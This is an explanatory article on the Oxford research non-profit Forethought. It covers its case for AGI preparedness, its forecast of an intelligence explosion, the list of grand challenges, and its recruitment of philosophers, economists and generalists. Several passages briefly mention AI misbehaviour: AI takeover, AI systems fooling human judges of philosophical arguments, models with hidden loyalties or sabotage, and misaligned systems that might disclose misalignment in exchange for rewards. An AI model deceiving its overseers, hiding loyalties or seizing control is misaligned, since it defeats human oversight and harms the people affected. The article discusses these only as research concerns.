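# Forethought's case for bringing philosophers, economists and generalists into AGI preparedness

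## Forethought and the questions it works on

Forethought is a research non-profit in Oxford, England. It studies how society should handle a rapid transition to superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than any human at almost all cognitive tasks. One of its founders, the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that much of this work lies outside machine learning and needs people who can reason across disciplines about questions with no settled method. He and his colleagues have made that argument since 2025 in a paper, a forum post, interviews and job adverts.

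MacAskill calls the work AGI preparedness. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any cognitive task as well as a human expert. Preparing for it means working out what challenges rapid AI progress will bring and what to do about them now. One challenge is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) agree that alignment is a serious problem, but they list many others, some of which will arrive before any superintelligence can help. They reject the view, held by many people who expect superintelligence, that everything depends on alignment. On that view, AI systems take control from humanity if alignment fails, and people can hand their remaining problems to the aligned systems if it succeeds.

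### From a discussion group to an institute

MacAskill was an associate professor of moral philosophy at Oxford and co-founded effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. He set up the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research inside the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2018, according to the EA Forum's *Forethought Foundation*. The present Forethought took its name and some of its early administration from that foundation, but has a new team and works on a new subject.

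Forethought started as a discussion group. MacAskill said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation he cofounded, that he had burned out by 2023 and decided to spend a year on research. He began meeting with Fin Moorhouse and Toby Ord, a philosopher known for his work on existential risk, and other people in Oxford joined them. By his account, the project changed when Max Dalton, who was also deciding what to do next, agreed to help turn the group into a research institute. Dalton is now its director.

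MacAskill also had in mind the precedent of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI. He attended the seminars for it in 2012 and 2013 and found them frustratingly remote from anything practical, but the ideas went on to shape the whole debate about misaligned AI. He hoped that early work on other AI challenges might have a similar influence.

In its launch post of March 2025, Forethought named four cofounders (Dalton, MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar) and said the project began in mid-2024 and intended to stay small. Two wealthy donors were funding it then. It has grown since. In *Research on how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent AI systems*, a funding appeal from about the end of 2025, it reported raising $5.2 million in twelve months. Its staff page, *About us*, lists 14 people, nine of them researchers.

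That is a small group for the amount it publishes. Its catalogue, *Our research*, held 82 items by November 2026. The best known after the March 2025 paper is probably *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, on how a handful of people could use AI to seize a state. MacAskill's *Better Futures* essays, from August 2025, are about making civilisation's future go very well, beyond ensuring that it survives. His 2026 work, listed on Forethought's *William MacAskill* page, includes a series on an international project to build AGI, a paper with Davidson on the character of AI systems, and one with Elliott Thornley on training AI systems to avoid gambles. In October and November 2026, Forethought published pieces on military command, on whether the United States can afford to slow its AI research, and on whether the first country to industrialise space could lock out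 the rest.

The evidence of Forethought's influence comes mostly from Forethought itself. In *Donate*, its staff write that 80,000 Hours credited them as a main influence on its ranking of the world's most pressing problems, which puts extreme concentration of power second. They also write that they advise people at leading AI companies.

### A century in a decade

Most of this rests on a premise from the March 2025 paper. MacAskill and Moorhouse predict an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI capabilities once AI can do the research that improves AI. They think it will more likely than not produce at least a century's worth of technological progress in a decade.

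To convey what that would be like, the paper imagines the past century happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project begins three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. If people sped up too, only the dates would change, but human thought, elections and treaty negotiations would still go at about their old pace. The paper compares this to living through the last hundred years while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

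The forecast rests on a comparison of growth rates, all of them estimates from early 2025. Worldwide human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. For AI, MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply several trends:

- The computing power that goes into training the largest models grows about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together these make "effective" training compute grow more than tenfold.
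- A tenfold gain in effective training compute makes a model of fixed ability roughly ten times cheaper to run.
- The stock of hardware for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year.

If developers spent all their gains on running more copies of equally able systems, the number of copies could grow 25-fold a year (10 × 2.5). The paper treats this as a minimum for the growth of AI research effort, since developers can also make the systems more capable. The paper's most quoted ratio comes from comparing growth rates. A 25-fold rise is growth of 2,400%, which is 600 times the 4% growth rate of human research effort.

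The ratio compares growth rates, and a tiny quantity can grow very fast without mattering, so the argument also requires AI research effort to match human research effort. The paper considers this fairly likely within a decade or two. Making a century of progress in the ten years after that would take far more than ten times the effort, because ideas get harder to find as a field matures and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. The paper estimates that research effort would have to increase 600-fold over the decade. In its conservative scenario, where training runs have stopped growing, AI research effort still rises ten-million-fold.

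The gap between those two numbers leaves a lot of room for error in any single trend. The argument is weaker on two other points. AI systems might be slow to reach parity on the open-ended parts of research, which benchmarks measure badly. Progress might also be limited less by thinking than by the time that drug trials and particle accelerators take. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that fast progress in fields such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology could make up for slower fields, and that abundant thought would go into designing much better experiments. They raise the required increase by a further factor of ten to allow for the problem, but that factor is a guess, and they offer no measurement to support it.

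A separate dispute concerns how much AI progress would accelerate. AI systems that improve AI software could set off a feedback loop without extra chips, but only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles software performance. The paper puts the chance of this at roughly even. Serhat, a commenter on Forethought's funding appeal, pointed out that a companion paper on this loop gives estimates for computer vision ranging from 0.8 to 2.4 doublings, which fall on both sides of the threshold of one. The objection is fair, but the conservative scenario does not assume the loop, so the projection of a century's progress in a decade does not depend on it.

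Forethought does not appear to have revised the growth figures. As of November 2026, none of the abstracts of its featured and most recent papers replaces the 25-fold rate. The later work is about how an intelligence explosion would happen. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord finds that the most extreme kind of growth, in which capability approaches infinity at a finite date, is harder to get than recent economic models suggest, because the time each cycle of the loop takes would have to shrink towards zero. In another paper, Davidson concludes that shortages of training data would slow an explosion but not prevent it. He added in Forethought's newsletter of 18 November 2026 that the evidence that has recently led people to expect AGI sooner should also make them think an intelligence explosion more likely.

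### The grand challenges

A hundred years of progress would also bring the problems of a hundred years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse call the most important ones grand challenges. A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* defines a grand challenge as a development where decisions about how to handle it change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1% of the difference in value between immediate, painless human extinction and a civilisation in which everyone is perfectly moral and works together for the best.

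The threshold is lower than it may sound. Suppose a technology brings a one-in-ten chance that a totalitarian regime permanently seizes 1% of all resources, and that value is proportional to the resources everyone else holds. The expected loss is 0.1% of value, so the technology just qualifies if good decisions could remove the risk. Existential risk, the older concept in this field, would exclude this case because it covers only threats to destroy humanity's long-term potential. The broader definition also works for someone who cares only about the next few decades. Nobody could apply it as a test, however, because it refers to an idealised observer's probabilities and the correct theory of value, so deciding which developments qualify is a matter of judgement.

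AI takeover comes first, and Forethought covers it briefly because others have written about it at length. Highly destructive technologies come next: engineered pathogens, nuclear arsenals many times their present size, and swarms of lethal, insect-sized drones, small enough that one for every person on Earth would fit in a single large aircraft hangar.

Another question is how AI could concentrate power. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order or change sides. An automated army and civil service, loyal by design, would remove that check. These systems could also produce value lock-in, where a group makes its own views permanent. The values of human supporters drift over generations, but a regime could store the values of its AI supporters and copy them unchanged.

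Existing law barely covers two further challenges. AI systems may come to have interests that matter morally, and somebody will have to decide what protections and rights these digital minds should get. And a country or company that took control of resources in space before its rivals did could turn a brief technological lead into lasting dominance without using force.

Competitive pressure makes much of this worse because it rewards whoever cuts corners on safety or ethics and pushes others to follow. It may also lead people to hand over more and more of society's functions to AI systems, until people have little influence left. Epistemic disruption is the effect of AI on how people reason and what they believe. AI could mass-produce persuasive falsehoods, or make people so wary of persuasion that they ignore good arguments too. But AI fact-checkers and forecasters might also leave everyone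 better informed.

The ninth entry is abundance, which counts as a challenge because the gains could be huge and still go to very few people. The list ends with "unknown unknowns", which Forethought suspects may make up most of the challenges to come.

### What it means to lack a method

People in AI safety often call a field like this pre-paradigmatic. The term goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn and his 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. In Kuhn's account, a mature science has a paradigm, a body of admired past work from which its members learn which questions are worth asking, how to approach them and what counts as a good answer. Most scientists spend their careers solving puzzles within it. Before a field has a paradigm, rival schools compete. Kuhn's examples include the study of light before Newton and of electricity before Franklin, when each writer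 had to build the subject from its foundations and could not assume that colleagues agreed on which facts needed explaining.

MacAskill and Moorhouse do not use the word in the body of their paper, so applying it to the grand challenges is an inference, though it fits how MacAskill describes the work. He told 80,000 Hours that the research is often "messy" and confusing, that it tends to cover many disciplines, and that universities do not really produce it. He is a moral philosopher, but he said he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would be like.

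Voting illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a country decides that some digital minds are persons and deserve political representation. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the obvious rule, "one AI instance, one vote", would give most political power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest. In a town of a thousand human voters, a single digital citizen that doubled its numbers every hour would have a majority after ten hours.

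The obvious fixes all have problems. Giving each original one vote to share among its copies would stop the rush to make copies, but copies that have lived apart for years may have different memories, jobs and opinions, so thousands of distinct individuals would be sharing one vote. A developer could also get round the rule by training many slightly different minds instead of copying one. Votes could depend on how far two copies have diverged, but there is no accepted measure of how different two minds must be to count as two. Capping the number of copies would protect the vote, but it would restrict what may be a basic freedom for these beings.

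Leaving out votes removes little of the difficulty. The paper also raises the question of how to add up the interests of thousands of near-identical instances. If each counts in full, anyone can outweigh all other interests by making enough copies. If they count as one, mistreating a second or a thousandth copy adds nothing to the wrong.

A political theorist might treat this as a problem of representation, a philosopher as one of personal identity, and an economist as one of incentives, since the rule changes how many copies people have reason to make. A computer scientist may first want to know what an instance is, when one set of stored weights can serve a million conversations at once. Each has methods for their own part of the question, but they have no shared way to decide which part comes first or when the whole question has been answered. In one respect they are worse off than Kuhn's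 electricians, who could at least go back to the laboratory, because experiments may show how copies behave but not how much each copy ought to count.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a few modest protections for digital people but no voting rule. The protections include a right to leave certain conditions permanently, with a ban on reloading a saved copy that had objected to being reloaded. On digital minds generally, they write that the most important task for now is to research which rights would be desirable and under what conditions, and that almost nobody has tried to do this.

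## The argument for researchers from outside machine learning

MacAskill wants many more people to work on questions like these. Put in order, his case has five premises:

1. How well the future goes does not depend on alignment alone. MacAskill and Moorhouse open *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* with this claim.
2. People cannot leave all the other challenges to an aligned superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse give their reasons in the fifth section of the same paper.
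3. Many of the open questions are conceptual or cross several disciplines. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that a background in ethics and philosophy helps with them.
4. Hardly anyone works on them. MacAskill argues this in a forum post of October 2025, addressed to the effective altruism movement, by comparison with technical safety work, the machine-learning research meant to make AI systems aligned, understood or safe to use.
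5. Early conceptual work can pay off. His evidence, from the 2025 interview, is the influence of the seminars behind Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

He concludes in the forum post that people going into these areas would be among the biggest wins for the movement, "generally more valuable than marginal technical safety or safety-related governance work". "Marginal" refers to the next person to join, given how many already do that work, so someone could accept this and still think that technical safety work matters more as a whole.

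### What cannot wait for superintelligence

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery, someone who searches for drug candidates by hand today makes a difference only until that AI arrives. They think work on nanotechnology and on technology for reshaping people's preferences can also wait, because both will probably come late, but they would still like a few people to know these subjects well.

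Other challenges will arrive before AI can help with them. A group inside a government or an AI company could use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and a later superintelligence would not undo the coup, because the group would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than AI takeover, because an AI system has an easier task if it is helping people who already hold some power. Mass persuasion by AI could also arrive before any AI that can help govern it. In some cases people could delay the challenge. For example, countries could agree not to let anyone send probes to settle other star systems until there has been time to think about how to govern them.

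Sometimes the chance to deal with a challenge comes before the challenge itself. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and those norms could affect how many drones they build later. In early 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last significant one had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and superintelligent advisers might not speed this up much. Politicians and chief executives also tend to hold their posts for years, so many of the people in charge during an intelligence explosion will have taken office before it began.

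Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will reach superintelligence first. The United States and China, for example, could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if they get there first. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that both countries should want this, because a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources is worth more than a 20% chance of controlling everything.

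The expected share is 20% either way, so the argument depends on diminishing returns. Suppose the value of a share is proportional to its square root. A certain 20% is then worth about 0.45 of the maximum, while a 20% chance of everything is worth 0.20. The favourite gains too, since a certain 80% is worth about 0.89 and an 80% chance of everything is worth 0.80. A government that valued every extra percentage point equally would be indifferent. Once the race is over, the winner has everything and would get nothing in return for giving up part of it.

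That is also why the promise has to be binding. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making it credible would be very challenging, and they suggest that AI could help. But if only advanced AI can do this, there may be little time between getting it and finding out who has won.

Early work can also change what help people get from AI and when they get it. Collecting good data or turning a vague problem into a well-defined one lets AI systems start on the problem sooner, and a few months could matter a great deal during an intelligence explosion. Civil servants may need new procurement rules before they can use the best systems.

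These are good reasons to start early, but several are reasons to involve diplomats, lawyers or campaigners more than researchers. MacAskill seems to accept this division of labour. He told 80,000 Hours that he visited Washington to find out how much policy his research should contain, and concluded that the people there would do policy work much better than he could. Researchers are most useful where nobody yet knows what a treaty or law should contain.

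### From a wider agenda to wider recruitment

Many of the grand challenges are not about how to build AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them to the problems of the Industrial Revolution, most of which were not about steam engines. Missile defence and space law are old subjects that AI would make urgent. Even the behaviour of AI systems raises questions that machine learning cannot answer. For example, a system instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the President might receive a presidential order that may be unconstitutional. Engineers can train the system to refuse when it is confident enough that the order is unconstitutional, but deciding how confident it must be is a matter for constitutional law and political theory.

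The challenges also interact. A single project to build AGI might reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but it would put more power in fewer hands. Rights for digital minds might give them less reason to seize power, but could rule out some methods of alignment. A specialist in one of these problems could easily make another worse, which is a reason to have some people work across several.

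In the 2025 interview, MacAskill described two ways of finding such problems. One is to model what would happen in the decade after AI matches humans at certain crucial tasks, and see what goes wrong. The other is to imagine a future with AGI that people would feel good about, and work backwards to find how they could fail to reach it. Both draw on more than one discipline, and the second requires some view of what a good society is.

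The paper has very little on who should do this work. In two sentences, MacAskill and Moorhouse write that each challenge needs at least some people with deep knowledge of it, who could work out sooner how much it matters and what to do now. They do not name philosophers or economists, and they mention other professions mostly for their influence. Machine-learning researchers, for example, could refuse to work for companies that cross certain lines, and journalists could expose bad behaviour. They also want governments to pay more for experts in AI policy, hardware governance and information security.

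The claim that a wider agenda calls for wider recruitment is partly an inference. It is reasonable, because people who already know a subject can usually start on it sooner. But a question outside machine learning does not require someone from outside the field, because researchers can learn new subjects, as when an engineer studies political theory or a philosopher learns how models work.

In February 2026, MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he wants people who are nerdy, careful and ethically concerned, free of partisan ideology and willing to think about very strange things. These are matters of temperament, and many engineers would fit the description. His premises support looking beyond machine learning for talent, but they do not show that any one profession is better suited than another.

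### How few people there are, and how few the field can take

MacAskill argues that many other areas are more neglected than technical safety. People can train for technical safety work through MATS and other fellowships, and he estimates that some employers offer starting pay of around $1 million a year, including equity. There is almost no way to enter many of the other areas. He also says that a public campaigner earns much less than a safety researcher and gets a lot more hate.

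The pay matters because money attracts people without anyone having to persuade them. If a good candidate turns down a million-dollar job, the employer will probably find someone nearly as good, but a job in AI rights may not exist until somebody creates it. Technical safety may still have too few people, though. High pay only shows what some companies will spend, and MacAskill and Moorhouse write that the risk of AI takeover is still much more neglected than it should be.

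In *A personal take on why you should work at Forethought maybe*, a post from autumn 2025, the Forethought researcher Lizka guessed that perhaps 50 people worldwide give this kind of work significant attention. Lizka called the work "preparadigmatic" and warned that the estimate could easily miss people, since they have no common language. Even if the true number is several times higher, it is small for a range of topics that includes space law and the welfare of digital minds.

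The evidence that early work pays off is weaker. *Superintelligence* is a single case, chosen because it succeeded, and MacAskill doesn't say how many conceptual projects led nowhere. The seminars also advanced the debate more than they helped solve the problem. More than a decade later, he and Moorhouse wrote that there was still no widely agreed solution to aligning and controlling advanced AI. Similar work on digital minds might produce a useful field and vocabulary but no answers in time.

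In the forum post, MacAskill proposes targets for the effective altruism movement. He thinks about 15% of its people should work mainly outside its established areas, such as global health, farm animals, AI safety and biological risks, and that this share should grow to 30% or more over time. He thinks at least half should be considering such a move in the next few years. He would also give the newer subjects at least 30% of the movement's teaching material. He doesn't claim these figures are precise, and they apply only to this movement, so they don't show how many lawyers or economists elsewhere should change jobs.

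His main caveat is that the areas cannot absorb many people yet, because they have few organisations and fellowships. He expects some people to build those organisations or work out which paths are viable at first, while most follow other careers and plan to switch later. He compares this stage to work on AI takeover and biological risk around 2014. So for now he advises most people who find the argument convincing to do something else first. In March 2026 Forethought published a follow-up by him and Moorhouse, *Concrete Projects in AGI Preparedness*.

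A commenter on the forum post, writing as cb, was more cautious. With so few mentors and so little feedback, a newcomer could easily achieve nothing or push a young field in a bad direction, so cb would not want the marginal recruit to join it. Unusually wise and thoughtful people might do well, but they would also do well in AI safety or governance. cb still thought it reasonable to keep these areas in mind for a move in three or four years, so the two positions differ mainly over whether the next few people to join would help.

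### Whether there is enough time

Wei Dai, who worked in cryptography research early in his career, argued in a comment on the forum post that at least one of these problems would probably remain dangerous without a long pause in AI development, perhaps of several decades. In his view, protecting the welfare of AI systems may depend on understanding consciousness, and the economics of AGI may favour concentrated power so strongly that no remedy works. Defending against AI persuasion may require advances in metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how it makes progress, and those advances could also take decades.

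He also worried that the recruits could make it harder to build agreement on a pause. People tend to be overconfident in their own ideas, and a movement built around these problems would include people whose income and status depended on having good solutions.

MacAskill replied that the aim should be to do as much expected good as possible, whether or not anyone fully solves a problem. He favours slowing the intelligence explosion, and in particular pausing when AI reaches human level. But he argued that the returns to extra time diminish at least as fast as they would on a logarithmic curve. On such a curve, every doubling of the time adds the same value, so stretching the explosion from six months to a year would be worth as much as stretching it from ten years to twenty, and it would take 6 extra months instead of 120. He suspected that returns diminish even faster, partly because more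 time adds nothing once a problem is solved.

Wei Dai replied that his original point didn't depend on the shape of the curve, but he gave reasons why returns might rise for a while. If a good future requires solving several problems, and failing at any of them loses most of its value, the chances of solving each one multiply. He asked readers to compare f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1+x/10) with its fourth power. He gave no units, but x could be years of delay and f(x) the chance of solving one problem. The fourth power would then be the chance of solving four such problems, if they are independent.

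| x | f(x) | Gain since previous row | f(x)⁴ | Gain since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | – | 0.063 | – |
| 10 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.316 | 0.254 |
| 20 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.586 | 0.270 |
| 30 | 0.938 | 0.063 | 0.772 | 0.186 |

For one problem, each decade brings half the gain of the decade before, but for four problems, the second decade brings more than the first. The curve for four is steepest at x = 10, when each problem has a 75% chance of being solved, and then it flattens too. With n problems, the curve is steepest when each has a 1/n chance of remaining unsolved, so a longer list makes later years more valuable.

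The example also shows how strong MacAskill's assumption is. The curve for a single problem is concave, but doubling x from 10 to 20 adds 0.125, while doubling it from 0.5 to 1 adds only about 0.016. On a logarithmic curve the two gains would be equal. The assumption therefore requires returns to diminish very steeply from the first months, which concavity alone does not guarantee.

Much depends on whether failure on one problem would really undo success on the others. A permanent dictatorship might ruin everything else, but better treatment of digital minds would be a gain in most futures, even if other things went badly. People can also make some progress without a full solution. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that rules on the design of digital minds should not wait for agreement on which systems are conscious, since that agreement is unlikely. Lawmakers could require that any sentient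 system be able to express its interests and refuse tasks for good reasons. This weakens the claim that nothing useful can happen until someone understands consciousness, though it does not answer Wei Dai's point about it.

MacAskill also hopes that AI systems will do much of the work, if people do the preparatory work first. Wei Dai thought this could backfire. He wrote that only human judgement can tell whether a philosophical argument is good, and that it may be easier for AI systems to fool the judges than to make real progress. In December 2025 he added that AI might speed up philosophy more than laboratory science, because philosophers don't have to wait for experiments. That could considerably shorten his estimate of decades, if somebody could check the results. If checking is the bottleneck, that is a reason to recruit people with good philosophical judgement, even if AI systems write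 most of the arguments.

The worry about overconfidence is harder to answer. Wei Dai said he learned self-doubt from cryptography, where people soon find the flaw in an idea its inventor thought secure. AGI preparedness has no such check. In a comment on Lizka's post, a research fellow six weeks into working at Forethought said they missed the quicker feedback of empirical research and worried that the team was "a bit of an echo chamber".

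Raymond D, who works on some of these topics, raised a related problem under MacAskill's post. Raymond D would not want to double the number of people working in these areas if all the new ones leaned towards consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make actions right or wrong. MacAskill replied to Wei Dai that effective altruism should not be the only community doing this work, but that almost nobody else was doing it. He pointed out that early work on alignment had come almost entirely from the same circles. His reply is a fair defence of starting within effective altruism, but it also gives a reason to bring in people from elsewhere soon.

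MacAskill has since become more openly sceptical of campaigns for a pause. He told 80,000 Hours in February 2026 that the ones he had seen seemed counterproductive, because companies could keep stockpiling chips while training stopped, and if one then broke the pause, AI would advance faster than before. He supported preparations for slowing down later, such as tracking the world's computing power and a plan for the United States and China to destroy chips together. Michael Dickens, another commenter on the forum post, asked in April 2026 why this groundwork was not already a top priority, since it needs an international agreement, defined red lines and a means of enforcement, and few people are working on it. It seems to belong on MacAskill's list by his own tests of importance and neglect, and much of it is work for lawyers and diplomats.

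## The roles and skills Forethought names

Forethought's job adverts give its most specific descriptions of the people it wants. In autumn 2025 it advertised for researchers at two levels in *(Senior) Research Fellow*, with a deadline of 2 November. Senior research fellows set their own direction, typically in areas that are "poorly understood and pre-paradigmatic", and might lead a small team. Research fellows may be early in their careers or switching fields. They mostly collaborate with senior fellows at first, but spend 20–50% of their time on their own ideas. Forethought also offered visits of 3 to 12 months at either level, for example to academics on sabbatical.

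A senior fellow should have a strong record of original research, particularly in poorly understood interdisciplinary areas, and their own view of what matters most. They also need to make steady progress without much guidance, because often nobody has thought about their question for longer than they have. Forethought wanted research fellows who had become obsessed with a project and done it well, most likely in academia but possibly elsewhere. Research fellows should also be good at both quantitative and conceptual reasoning.

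The advert doesn't require a particular degree or experience of machine learning. Most of its criteria are work habits that a historian or a software engineer could have as easily as a philosopher. But the senior post requires a research record, which probably narrows the field considerably, since few employers pay people to do original work on questions like these.

The usual UK salary was £130,000 to £150,000 for senior fellows and £80,000 to £105,000 for research fellows, with slightly more in Berkeley, California, where Forethought has a second office. That is well above what most British universities pay a philosopher, but far below the $1 million or so that MacAskill says some safety researchers can start on. So the pay on its own is more likely to attract academics than machine-learning engineers.

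Forethought also offered £10,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate for senior fellow, and £5,000 for a research fellow. On its referral form, Forethought suggested thinking of researchers who would like more freedom than industry or academia gives them, the smartest early-career researchers, and favourite bloggers or commenters on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI.

By November 2026, Forethought had five research fellows: Mia Taylor, Linch Zhang, Zach Stein-Perlman, Hazel Browne and James Tillman. Its staff list gives no joining dates, so it is unclear which of them joined through the 2025 round. Moorhouse is no longer on the list, though the Berkman Klein Center's page *Fin Moorhouse* described him as a Forethought research fellow for an event in April 2026.

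The August 2026 version of Forethought's *Careers* listed only one vacancy with a deadline, for someone to help run the organisation. Others could send an expression of interest at any time, and work on extreme concentration of power had a separate form. Forethought also invited researchers to bring their own agendas, including ones that show where its existing work is wrong.

### What the staff studied and what they work on

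Forethought says its staff have backgrounds in computer science, history, economics, physics, philosophy and mathematics. Several staff members combine two of these fields. Browne studied mathematics in Sydney and economics at LSE and MIT, and worked as a grantmaker before joining, according to Forethought's *Hazel Browne*. Davidson has a degree in physics and philosophy and has worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute, according to his MATS profile. Taylor studied mathematics and computer science, according to Forethought's *Mia Taylor*, and then spent three years at the Center on Long-term Risk.

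The one gap Forethought mentions is technical, as it would like to hire people who think about what future model architectures might be like. It doesn't explain why, but much of its work depends on what those architectures turn out to be. For example, anyone who wants to bargain with an AI system needs to know whether it will have stable goals and whether its many copies will share them.

Forethought does not say which disciplines its research topics call for, so any match has to be inferred. Philosophy most clearly matches the work on AI character that MacAskill and Davidson published in March 2026. AI character means the dispositions that developers try to give a system, such as honesty or a readiness to refuse harmful requests. Someone has to decide whether a system should obey every law, including unenforced laws and those passed by an illegitimate government, and when it should refuse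 to help with an apparent power grab that breaks no obvious law. These are questions in ethics and the philosophy of law, but some decisions about AI character depend on evidence, such as evidence about which responses work best for a user with psychosis.

Economics is useful for the work on moral public goods, the subject of a February 2026 paper by MacAskill, Davidson and Taylor. People benefit from an ordinary public good, such as clean air, whether or not they paid for it. A moral public good is an outcome that many people want on ethical grounds, no matter who brings it about.

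Suppose each of 1,000 rich people thinks a dollar of help for the poor is worth one cent of their own spending. None of them will donate, because each would give up a dollar for something worth a cent to them. But if they all pay a dollar, the poor receive $1,000, which is worth $10 to each donor. All of them would therefore vote for a one-dollar tax to help the poor, although none would give voluntarily. How much good people do can depend on whether they can make joint agreements, even if their values stay the same.

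Forethought and MATS list no economics degree for any of the paper's three authors, but Davidson also wrote a series of reports on whether AI could cause explosive economic growth. This supports the view that able people can learn a neighbouring subject, although it doesn't show that they do it as well as a specialist would.

The nearest thing to an appeal for economists is a footnote in MacAskill's October 2025 forum post, *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*. He models the movement as a machine that turns money (K) and labour (L) into value (V), with A for its culture, institutions and knowledge:

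V = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

He then argues that money is a poorer substitute for labour than this formula implies, and offers a second one, with ρ below zero:

V = A(K^ρ·L^(1−ρ))^(1/ρ)

In the second formula, MacAskill mistakenly multiplies a money term and a labour term. The standard version adds them: V = A(αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ). With ρ = −1, his formula reduces to V = A·K/L², so doubling the number of people would cut the value they produce to a quarter. MacAskill warns readers that he is not an economist and hopes that Philip Trammell, or someone like him, will supply a better model. Trammell is an economist and had already written a supplement to the *Better Futures* essays with him. Nothing in the post depends on the formula, but a mistake like this would matter for some of Forethought's other conclusions, which come from growth models.

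### Eight projects and the people they need

MacAskill and Moorhouse described work for a wider range of people in *Concrete Projects in AGI Preparedness* (March 2026). The newsletter version, Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, lists eight projects in rough order of the authors' enthusiasm. For four of the projects, they mention the kind of person who would be useful.

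| Project | What it would do | People mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| AI character evaluation | Test AI systems against their developers' published rules, and press for better rules | None |
| Automated macrostrategy | Make AI better at strategic and philosophical reasoning | People with good judgement; graduate students in fields such as philosophy |
| AI security assessment | Check models for sabotage and hidden loyalties | People with US national security expertise |
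| Deals with AI systems | Reward misaligned systems for admitting it and helping with alignment | None |
| Tools for collective reasoning | Score public figures on their claims and predictions, for example | None |
| Tools for coordination | Help rivals to negotiate, and to verify deals without revealing secrets | None |
| Space governance institute | Study how AI and activity in space affect each other | Experts in space law |
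| Coalition of machine-learning scientists | Organise boycotts if AI developers cross agreed red lines | A former machine-learning researcher, perhaps with an experienced campaigner |

No project calls for economists, and philosophers appear only in the second, as possible teachers of AI systems. Macrostrategy is research on the largest questions about how the transition to advanced AI should go. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI is worse at it than at skills that are easier to train, because there are few good examples to learn from and correct answers are hard to produce. The people who usually rate a model's answers during training may not be good judges of it either. An organisation could therefore pay philosophy students to rate arguments or write examples. Oesterheld and colleagues have built a dataset of this kind, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think training would probably need dozens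 of times as many ratings.

Forethought guesses that such efforts could bring useful AI macrostrategy forward by three to six months. If so, philosophers with good judgement could contribute without writing a paper on the grand challenges. The project would also partly address Wei Dai's worry that only people can tell whether a philosophical argument is good, though its value would depend on choosing the right raters.

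Space governance is a good example of work for a research generalist, someone who works across disciplines on poorly defined questions. To assess the risk that whoever reaches space resources first locks everybody else out, a researcher has to ask whether engineers could build self-replicating industry beyond Earth, whether international law would forbid it, and whether economists would expect it to become a natural monopoly. Proposed remedies range from export controls to a ban on interstellar travel until 2100.

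In March 2026, Forethought was running a six-month fellowship on space, with three full-time scholars and the equivalent of one or two more people in support and research. MacAskill and Moorhouse were much less confident about this project than about their others, because space might start to matter only late in an intelligence explosion. Part of a generalist's job in this area is to find out whether anyone should work on it yet.

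The fourth project, making deals with AI systems, needs an even more unusual mix of skills. It would need lawyers to write contracts with AI systems that are binding under current law, and someone to hold the money in escrow. Machine-learning researchers could deliberately train models to be misaligned, then test whether promising a reward gets them to disclose it. Few people could do all of this, so the founder's main task may be to find and manage specialists.

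### Two meanings of "generalist"

MATS's *Forethought* describes the mentoring that Forethought offers to MATS trainees. In it, Forethought's staff call themselves "generalists from lots of different backgrounds", meaning research generalists. The mentoring also gives newcomers a way into macrostrategy through a programme best known for technical safety work, so the route MacAskill found missing exists on a small scale.

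AI safety organisations more often use "generalist" for someone who runs, staffs or builds organisations and programmes. Forethought's 2026 advert, *Operations Associate / Manager*, is for a junior job of this type in Oxford, paying £75,000 to £100,000. The person would handle payroll, staff policies, cybersecurity and research retreats for 15 staff. Forethought wanted somebody reliable, organised and attentive to detail, and thought an excellent new graduate could do the job.

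Forethought also planned to try out an incubation programme in 2026, which would recruit people and help them start projects based on its research. By November its staff included a Head of Foundry, who presumably runs the programme. Founders would need some of both skills, since they would have to understand a problem nobody has defined well and hire people to work on it.

The evidence of a shortage in 2026 is about operations generalists and comes mainly from the organisers of the Generator Residency, a three-month programme planned for that summer for 15 to 30 such people. They counted roughly 20 fellowships for AI safety researchers, with 2,000 to 2,500 places expected that year, and about seven fellowships for everyone else, with around 300 places. They also reported that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a vacancy for other work may attract hundreds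 of applications but often only zero to five from people who meet the main requirements.

These organisers run talent programmes and had spoken to about 30 senior people in the field, so they were well placed to know about the shortage. But they were also advertising a programme to fix it, and their hiring figures are anecdotal. A separate group collected seven interviews and one written reply from people who run AI safety organisations, and found that the shortage was less uniform. Most of those organisations hired through personal connections, and one small research organisation no longer had a hiring problem because somebody had recommended a good candidate. Some of the shortage may therefore come from how the organisations look for candidates.

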